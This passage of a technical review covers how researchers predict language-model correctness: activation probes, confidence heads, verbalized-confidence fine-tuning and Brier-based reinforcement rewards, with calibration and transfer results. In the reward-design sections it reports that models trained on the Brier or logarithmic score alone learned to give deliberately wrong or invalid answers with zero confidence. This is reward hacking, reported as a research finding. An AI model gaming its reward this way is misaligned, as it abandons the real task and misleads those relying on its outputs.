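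The probe could also partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had reached it. A tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, the probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. This doesn't show that it can predict correctness from the question alone, because by then the activations reflect everything the model has written, including any progress toward the answer.

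Zhang and colleagues weighted right and wrong answers differently in the loss because strong models make few mistakes. So did *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). This is common, but it changes the output that the loss rewards. If right answers carry a weight of *c* and wrong answers a weight of 1, the best output for questions with a success rate of *q* is no longer *q* but

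$$p=\frac{cq}{cq+1-q}.$$

Suppose 80% of answers are right and the weights give both classes equal influence, so that *c* = 0.25. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time should then receive a score of 0.5. The weighting doesn't change the ranking, but the scores need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tuned the weight for each probe, which may explain why most of their scores were still well calibrated.

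The newer heads differ mainly in their inputs. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) introduces Gnosis, which adds about 5 million parameters to a frozen model. These process the model's activations and its attention maps, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer to score each step of a chain of reasoning. The training labels come from a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1 or from the original model itself. When the original model supplies the labels, the transformer learns to reproduce that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

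*Confidence Geometry* restricts the input the most. Its network receives only a sequence of numbers that gives the model's confidence as it writes, without the question, the reasoning, the answer or any activations, so it can't recognize a topic from the words. But even this restriction doesn't remove shared difficulty, because a model's confidence also varies with how hard a problem is for models in general.

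A small head can be enough to predict correctness. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (November 2026), Alves and Vermeersch trained a head with 2,305 parameters, one weight for each final-layer activation of Google's Gemma 2 2B plus a constant. The head reads the activations after the model has answered, and software uses its score to decide which answers need human review. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Scores that the model wrote itself did about as well as guessing.

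About 98% of the test answers came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage given to the model. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the head's AUROC was only 0.62. Its overall performance may therefore reflect how well it predicts correctness in reading comprehension more than whether the model can recall facts.

The head was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.22. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. Overall, 81% of answers were correct, which implies that about 55% of those it scored below 0.5 were correct too, so the scores were too low. The Brier score of 0.16 was no better than that of always predicting the average accuracy, and would be about 0.09 without the miscalibration. Alves and Vermeersch point out that rescaling can correct calibration afterwards, but it can't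 improve a poor ranking if it preserves the order of the scores.

These results don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues' finding that frozen features fall short. Kapoor and colleagues tested on a collection of questions that was not in the training data, whereas the figures above are for test questions from the same collections as the training questions. Their probe also read only the last layer, which was usually not the best layer in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments. Frozen activations clearly contain a good deal of information about correctness. Finding out whether tuning the model adds much more would require testing both methods on the same models and data.

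### Which network the score describes

In the 2022 recipe, the original model generates the 30 answers, and fine-tuning then changes all of its weights to predict how those answers were graded. The result is a second network whose score is a prediction about the original model's answers.

| Study | What training changes | What the predictor sees | Network that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | All weights and a head | Question | The model before tuning |
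| Kapoor and colleagues, LoRA designs | Adapters, with or without a head | Question and answer | The model without adapters |
| Yax and colleagues | Adapters and a head | Instruction and question | The model without adapters |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Probe only | Question | The same model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probe only | Question and reasoning so far | The same model |
| Alves and Vermeersch | Head only | Passage, question and answer | The same model |

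Yax and colleagues make the split explicit in their loss. For a question *x*, it is based on the squared difference

$$\big(\text{score}_{\phi}(x)-\text{accuracy}_{\theta}(x)\big)^2,$$

where θ stands for the original weights and φ for the weights with adapters. Accuracy here is the probability that the original model gives to the correct option, which the researchers can read off directly, with no need for 30 samples. Only φ changes during training, and nothing in the loss rewards the adapted network for remaining able to answer questions, which explains why it can no longer do so.

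Kapoor and colleagues' penalty keeps the tuned network close to the original, but they too use one set of weights to answer and another to judge. LoRA makes this easy, because software can switch the adapters off for the answer and on for the score. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single network that does both, but every training step could then change the answers and make their grades out of date while the network was still learning from those grades.

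The two networks can also receive different prompts. Yax and colleagues put an instruction to estimate accuracy before the question, but the original model answers without that instruction. So even without adapters, the activations that produce the score would differ from those that produce the answer.

A probe that reads a frozen model's activations on the question does use the model's own states. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read the activations at the last token, and the model computes the first token of its answer from those same activations. But a classifier that the researchers fitted makes the judgment, and the model does not use the result. Fine-tuning makes a language model judge for itself, but the states it draws on belong to a modified copy of the original model.

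That copy may still be informative about the original, because it starts with the same weights and so inherits the same stored facts and probably much of the machinery for retrieving them. If the original can't retrieve the name of a musical, the copy may fail in the same way and give a low score. But the copy could also give accurate scores by learning the original's track record from the grades, and tuning billions of weights leaves far more room for this than fitting 2,305 numbers does.

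Training a different network on the same grades can help tell them apart. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with their two 12B models, and the copy of the original model predicted better than the different network in only one of the two cases.

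## Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to write its confidence as part of its answer, without an added head. Kadavath and colleagues dropped this idea after early experiments. The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a percentage (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022). They knew of no earlier model that could put calibrated confidence in its own answers into words.

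### A difficulty rating as the label

The training problems came in about 100 types, which differed in the operation, the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. Lin and colleagues generated 100 problems of each type, had GPT-3 answer them, and calculated the share it got right. They used this share as the label for every problem of that type, which gave about 10,000 training examples.

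The label therefore measures how often GPT-3 gets that type of problem right, and doesn't depend on whether the particular answer is correct. In one example, GPT-3 correctly answers that 51 is 7 less than 58, and the label is 44%. In another, it correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, and the label is 19%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this method can produce poor labels. It might assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100", for example, because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplications.

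Two details fit the idea that the model learned to sort problems into categories. The model apparently wrote only percentages that had occurred as labels in training. When the researchers replaced the percentages with five words, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than five words on a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as expressing its own uncertainty. They argue that GPT-3 could not have copied the way people express doubt, because its strengths differ from theirs. It did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. It also did not merely translate the probabilities of its answers into percentages, since the types of problem on which its stated confidence performed well overlapped only modestly with those on which the probabilities did. Simple features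 such as the number of digits did not fully explain the results either.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" argues that GPT-3 already had the features it needed to estimate its confidence. With only 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, its confidence on new kinds of arithmetic was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's. Fifty examples cover few of the possible problems, so it would be difficult to learn new features from them. GPT-3's embeddings of questions and answers (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) also separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well.

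"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" calls this evidence tentative, and it does not settle whether the percentages express GPT-3's own uncertainty. A feature that GPT-3 had before fine-tuning could just as easily represent how hard a problem is in general as how likely GPT-3 is to solve it. The embeddings also came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to compare the meaning of texts, not from the version that produced the answers.

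### Learning from individual grades

Grading each answer separately would avoid averaging, but ordinary fine-tuning works badly with such grades. Suppose a model gets two thirds of a group of similar questions right, and the training text says "100%" after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one. Next-token training teaches the model to give "100" a probability of two thirds and "0" one third. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will write "100%" for every question in the group.

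ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, solves this with a loss that takes into account what the numbers mean. The model answers a question and begins to write its confidence. At that point, the method reads off the probability *w*ᵢ that it gives to each whole number *i* from 0 to 100, rescaled so that these probabilities sum to 1. The loss, which Li and colleagues call the tokenized Brier score, is

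$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, splitting the probability between "100" and "0" costs 0.44 on average, and putting all of it on "67" costs 0.22.

This loss favours the percentage nearest to the true chance. The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for the individual percentages, so no mixture can do better than the best single percentage, which is the nearest one.

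They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 36% of HotpotQA test questions and very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.48. Training cut the ECE to 0.04 but raised the AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.74. The model could already rank its answers fairly well, so it mainly learned to state lower numbers. Its accuracy fell to 33%.

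The ranking improved much more for Mistral's Ministral 8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.79 while its ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.10. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was still badly overconfident after training. Its ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.42, and its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

Writing the confidence in words seems to add little information. Li and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on the frozen Llama model's last activations, starting from the model's own output weights. On HotpotQA, the linear layer's AUROC was 0.736 and ConfTuner's was 0.738. Across all five test sets, the linear layer averaged 0.656 and ConfTuner averaged 0.674.

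The same loss can train one model to judge another. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. About three quarters of this advantage came from one of the five test sets. Llama may not have had better information, because GPT-4o had no confidence training. But the result shows that a rater can match the confidence stated by a model without such training, even if the rater has no access to that model's internal states.

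### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning trains the answers and the confidence together. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. Developers usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* as well, and used the reward

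$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If *p* is the true chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The squared difference is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model gets its highest average reward, *p*², by stating the true chance. When *p* is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The usual right-or-wrong reward averages 0.6 whatever confidence the model states, so it does not discourage overconfidence.

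The reward also favours accuracy, because *p*² increases with *p*. On average, the model receives more for honestly stating 60% on a good answer than for honestly stating 10% on a poor one. The Brier score alone does not favour accuracy in this way, because it gives an honest model −*p*(1 − *p*) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0, the maximum, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

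Even with the reward for accuracy, some proper scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a guessing game in which the model saw a few random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic reward, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer and a confidence of 0, whereas with the Brier reward it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward.

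In this method, the same network answers the question and states its confidence. Reinforcement learning grades new answers throughout training, which avoids Kapoor and colleagues' concern about outdated grades. But like the losses described earlier, the reward is the same whether the model bases its confidence on its own internal state or on recognizing that the question is difficult.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. The model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, which any competent reader could do. In the main test, all the evidence was present.

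Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 40% to 63%, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.50) and was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.37). With the new reward, accuracy was 62%, the AUROC 0.69 and the ECE 0.03. On six other datasets, the new reward produced an average AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a repeat of the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, the ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

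The improvement in ranking on HotpotQA is less impressive than the improvement in calibration, because the average probability of the answer's tokens already had an AUROC of 0.72 in the model with ordinary training, though it was very overconfident. Low calibration error can also be a coincidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gave a confidence of 85–100% on nearly everything, which made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

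The model's confidence in different answers was not always coherent either. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to at most 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more, even with the new reward. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) later extended the method to models that write several answers at once, each with its own confidence, and trained them to keep the total within 1 when only one answer can be right.

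### The same reward as an average over users

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the same formula in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by considering when a model should decline to answer. They assumed a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least *t*. They first put this threshold in the prompt and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. In practice, the threshold had little effect on the model, which declined too often even when *t* was 0.

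They then had the model state a confidence *q* and let software decide, showing the answer only if *q* was at least *t*. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for declining. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2q-q^2,$$

and a wrong answer earns −*q*². These are exactly the values of *c* − (*q* − *c*)² for *c* = 1 and *c* = 0. The reward that Damani and colleagues used can therefore also be read as the average benefit to users with every possible tolerance for error. A different mix of users gives a different scoring rule. If most users accept either almost any risk or almost none, for instance, the result resembles cross-entropy.

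Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, its accuracy rose from 29% to 40% and its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an accuracy of 36% and an AUROC of 0.79. On the easier AIME 2024 competition, accuracy rose from 59% to 76% and AUROC from 0.79 to 0.96. These AUROCs are much higher than those Damani and colleagues obtained, though the models and tests differ.

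The model then answered SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without any further training. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56, so some of its ability to rank its answers carried over from mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both of these much larger models. Always stating 6% confidence would have made the model almost perfectly calibrated, because it answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

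The training algorithm also uses a second network, called a critic, which predicts the reward from the text written so far. This makes the critic a kind of confidence head. On BeyondAIME, its calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the stated confidence, and it ranked answers about as well. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was much worse, at 0.67, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.73.

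### Confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* asks for two numbers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, train a model to state its confidence *q* in its answer and a separate confidence *r* in the reasoning that led to it. The model writes both after the answer. The reward is the one above minus a penalty:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2-\begin{cases}0.4\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

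Training never grades the reasoning, so *r* has no label. The penalty also shifts the stated confidence that earns the highest average reward away from the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best values to state are about 57% for the answer and 46% for the reasoning. The reward thus encourages slight underconfidence, which reduces the average error of a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

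Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics sets and six sets from other fields. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE in mathematics was 0.40 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.22 with the method of Damani and colleagues, and 0.18 with RL-ARC. The AUROC with RL-ARC was only 0.60. With RL-ARC, the newer Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.76 with the method of Damani and colleagues. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RL-ARC and the method of Damani and colleagues had similar AUROCs in mathematics (0.81 and 0.80), but RL-ARC preserved more of the model's accuracy (57% against 52%).

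One of Lee and Lee's checks shows how little a low ECE can mean. They randomly reassigned the Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences among the questions, so that each confidence was unrelated to its question. The ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 in mathematics and from 0.16 to 0.19 on the other datasets. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning remained after the shuffling, so for this model most of it came from a change in how often the model used each confidence level. Lee and Lee conclude that the improvement did not come solely from this change, because the real confidences still did better. The model answered 89% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly, but its ECE there was 0.25, worse than the 0.10 after ordinary training.

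The results also depend heavily on the setup. When Lee and Lee retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Wu and colleagues' method, its AUROC in mathematics was 0.50. Qwen3-8B reached 0.71, well below the 0.90 that Wu and colleagues reported for a smaller model of the same family on very hard problems.

The table compares models before and after training. In studies that used reinforcement learning, ordinary rewards would also have produced most of the accuracy gain in the field the model was trained on.

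| Study and training data | Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 36% → 33% | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| | | Four other sets | 66% → 64% | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 40% → 62% | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
| | | Six other sets | 53% → 56% | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
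| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.67 |
| | | Five other sets | 48% → 51% | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | BeyondAIME | 29% → 40% | 0.63 → 0.18 (smoothed) | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| | | SimpleQA | 6% → 6% | 0.82 → 0.46 (smoothed) | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
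| | | Six other sets | 44% → 47% | 0.49 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 56% → 66% | 0.42 → 0.15 | 0.51 → 0.83 |
| | | Six other sets | 51% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.69 |

### Reading a state or checking the work

In Damani and colleagues' method, the model writes a solution, an answer and an analysis of what might be wrong before it states its confidence as a number. By then, it can check the written work as it could check someone else's, so the number doesn't have to reflect any state the model was in when it first read the question.

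The model's stated confidence usually varied little across repeated analyses of a single solution, but it varied noticeably more when the model wrote a new solution to the same question each time. The stated confidence therefore depends on the particular attempt as well as on the question.

Explicit training in checking also improved the ranking. The model's analyses of mathematics problems were generic and rarely mentioned specific steps, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write step-by-step checks of 500 solutions and fine-tuned the model on these before reinforcement learning. The AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to write in the first person, as if it had produced the solutions itself, so the model learned to express doubts about "my" solution from text written by a different model.

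This version's accuracy outside mathematics fell to 44%, compared with 51% without the extra fine-tuning. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 50%.

Most of the improvement remains without the written analysis, however. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of ordinary training. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only to 0.34. But the model that skipped the analysis still wrote out its reasoning and answer before stating its confidence, so this test doesn't isolate a state that existed before the model started writing.

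Asking for the confidence before the answer comes closer to testing whether a model can predict its own correctness. When Li and colleagues did this with their trained Llama model, AUROC hardly changed on HotpotQA, falling from 0.74 to 0.73, but it fell from 0.70 to 0.62 on GSM8K. Most of the useful information about a general-knowledge question was apparently available before the answer, whereas writing the answer added more information in mathematics. Part of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar order, since the model had learned to state its confidence after answering. Even this test can fail for models that reason at length, because they may solve the problem before giving their confidence.

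The critic in Wu and colleagues' experiments produces a value at every token, which shows in more detail what such an estimate responds to. The value fell when the model ran into a contradiction, guessed, or used up its token budget without much progress, and it rose when the model verified a result. It did not fall when the model made the mistake that later led to the contradiction. The critic thus responded to visible signs of trouble in the text and would probably have missed an error that left no such signs.

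If a written solution contains evidence of whether it is correct, another model should be able to use that evidence. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict correctness from written solutions, some with an analysis and some without. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 7 billion did about equally well either way. They conclude that a large enough classifier can infer what it needs from the solution alone.

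On HotpotQA, a 7B classifier also predicted correctness almost as well as the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69. In mathematics, it did better than the stated confidence of the model without the extra fine-tuning, with 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier was not fully independent of the model that wrote the solutions, because both started from the same pretrained weights.

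On unfamiliar datasets, the HotpotQA model's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than the classifier did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, reinforcement learning adapts it to its own changing performance, and it can draw on the internal representations that produced the solution. Only the third would involve privileged access to the model's own states, and their experiments do not separate it from the other two.

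## Does the score carry over to new tasks and changed contexts?

A predictor that has learned only which topics a model tends to fail on should do poorly on new kinds of tasks. It would also give a question the same score whether or not the prompt contained the answer, even though useful information in the prompt changes the model's current state. Researchers have therefore tested trained predictors on unfamiliar tasks and with altered prompts.

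If the score carries over to new tasks, it must depend on more than a list of topics. It could still reflect how hard questions are in general rather than anything specific to the model, since many signs of a hard question are the same in different fields. Similarly, a question whose prompt contains the answer looks easy to any reader, even one who has no information about the model.

A model's activations contain a lot of information about general difficulty, so a probe that reads them can pick up mostly what makes a problem hard for people. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the model answered. They used problems from American school mathematics competitions, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students,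 but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Noise explains part of the gap, since one model's success rates came from only five attempts per problem, but the gap was also wide for two models with 50 attempts per problem.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

Kadavath and colleagues tested their 52B model's trivia-only head on new tasks and compared it with the head trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. Neither head had been trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

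| Test | AUROC, trivia head | AUROC, four-task head | Brier, trivia head | Brier, four-task head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia head ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, so it must have learned more than a list of trivia topics. But harder arithmetic problems tend to have longer numbers, and a head could use that length without any information about the model. The ranking was much weaker on the other three tasks, where the wording reveals less about difficulty.

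The probabilities carried over worse than the ranking. On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia had an excellent AUROC but a Brier score of 0.194, which fell to 0.042 once training included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because it gave low scores to nearly everything. The head was mostly underconfident on new tasks.

GSM8K is the only task in the table that neither head was trained on, so it tests whether broader training helps on new tasks. AUROC rose from 0.624 with the trivia head to 0.752 with the four-task head, though that head's training data included arithmetic, which made GSM8K less unfamiliar. The four-task head was overconfident on GSM8K, whereas the trivia head had been mostly underconfident. The model failed most GSM8K problems, so low confidence scores were usually right and the Brier scores overstate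 how good the predictions were.

### Probes that stop at mathematics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a similar test, applying their simple probe trained on TriviaQA, unchanged, to five other datasets. On the same datasets, they also tested their text-embedding classifier, which has no access to the model's activations. The ranges below cover six models.

| Test | Probe, AUROC | Text classifier, AUROC |
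|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier usually did better than the probe on trivia and worse on the other factual sets, as one would expect if the classifier had learned more about topics and the probe more about something general. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the model contains a signal of competence that the question text lacks. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because an embedding built to represent meaning may contain little information about how obscure a name is, while the activations of almost any language model might reveal it. The probe could then transfer by detecting familiarity, which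 is largely shared across models.

On GSM8K the probe's accuracy was close to chance, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about mathematics may involve separate internal checks. The same probe did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so the difficulty can't be with numbers as such.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on mathematics, again using activations from before the answer, and obtained AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on MATH and 0.63 to 0.77 on GSM8K. The activations therefore do contain information about success on word problems, and the older result shows only that a direction learned from trivia doesn't predict it.

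Even within mathematics, transfer depended on the model. For three Qwen2.5 models that write fairly short solutions, a probe trained on GSM8K lost only 0.05 to 0.08 of AUROC on MATH compared with a probe trained on MATH. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and for gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, it lost 0.15 to 0.31. Models that reason at length now dominate hard mathematics, and the transfer results from older models may be too optimistic for them. (The researchers also tested transfer to AIME, but with 30 test problems the AUROCs ran from 0.21 to 1.00.)

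In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three models on each of seven datasets and tested every probe on all seven. For each test question, they estimated the model's success rate from 100 answers and measured the probe's squared error against that rate, so a perfect predictor would score 0. They conclude that probes carry over reasonably well within a field, especially mathematics, but not consistently between fields.

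The conclusion about fields is sound, but some of the success within a field is due to the models' high accuracy. The three models solve 93% to 96% of GSM8K, so any predictor that gives high chances of success does well there. For Olmo-3-7B, the probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.038 on GSM8K. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.043, based on the random baseline that Yang and colleagues publish for a slightly lower temperature.

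The models answer only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA's obscure questions correctly, so always predicting 0 would give errors of at most 0.019, 0.031 and 0.039 for the three models. Probes trained on TriviaQA did worse, with errors of 0.040, 0.059 and 0.089, even though moving from one factual set to another counts as transfer within a field. Probes trained on GSM8K, where nearly every answer was right, still gave high scores on SimpleQA and had errors of 0.52 to 0.86.

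A probe for Olmo trained on a mix of TriviaQA and GSM8K was nearly as good on each dataset as the probe trained on that dataset alone. On MMLU, it did slightly worse than either of the specialized probes. This fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that training on more tasks helped mostly on the tasks they had added.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that probes can transfer poorly between datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, although probes fitted to each of those datasets separated right answers from wrong ones well. On HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular. Joint training on several datasets raised transfer by 23 to 42 points on two datasets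 for three of the models.

Reading the activations after the model has reasoned doesn't solve the problem either. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that detects errors in written solutions to MATH problems. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe scored only 0.54 to 0.55, while probes trained on ARC scored 0.63 to 0.69. These failures suggest that either tasks don't all share a single internal measure of confidence or the probes didn't find it.

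An exception appears in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which tested whether probes for a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model transferred among three datasets. The Llama probes were 18.9 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome on the datasets they were trained on, and 15.2 points more accurate on the others. The transferred Gemma and Qwen probes were, on average, less accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Accuracy can drop sharply when the success rate changes, even if a probe still ranks answers well, so the differences between models may be smaller than they look.

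### New subjects and new formats

A fine-tuned predictor seems to carry over better than a probe on a frozen model, at least when the predictor also sees the answer. Kapoor and colleagues trained a LoRA predictor on data with almost no social science, but it did about as well on the social science subjects in MMLU as on the others.

They then trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on the same kind of questions without the options, and also did the reverse. Transferring from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. The frozen probe failed to transfer, while the LoRA predictor with a written prompt did better than a probe trained on open-ended questions. In a third test, the LoRA predictor gave lower scores to questions with no known answer than an untrained true-or-false prompt did.

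This is the strongest of the older results on transfer, and it is useful in practice. But it is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a predictor that sees the answer can check it in any subject, and an outside reader can often tell when a question has no answer.

### Stated confidence on unfamiliar questions

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on multiplication and division and on arithmetic questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They compared its stated confidence with a predictor trained to give "True" a high probability after correct answers, the probability the model gave its answer without fine-tuning, and the constant that best fitted the training data.

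| Method | Several correct answers: Brier / ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Trained "True" probability | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Untrained answer probability | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

GPT-3's stated confidence generalized reasonably well to the first set but not to multiplication and division, though Lin and colleagues say it did for both. On the first set, the model's median accuracy across types of problem was 65%, against 21% in training, and its stated confidence rose, though not enough. A forecaster who knew the average accuracy on the new questions and always stated it would have scored about 0.244, worse than the model's 0.220. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did no better than this kind of constant forecast and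 was less well calibrated.

A separate comparison in the same study casts some doubt on the first result. On questions with several answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.290, only slightly better than the 0.297 of a simple model that saw only the operation, the number of digits and the number format. The gap was wider on multiplication and division, where stated confidence scored 0.127 and the simple model 0.177.

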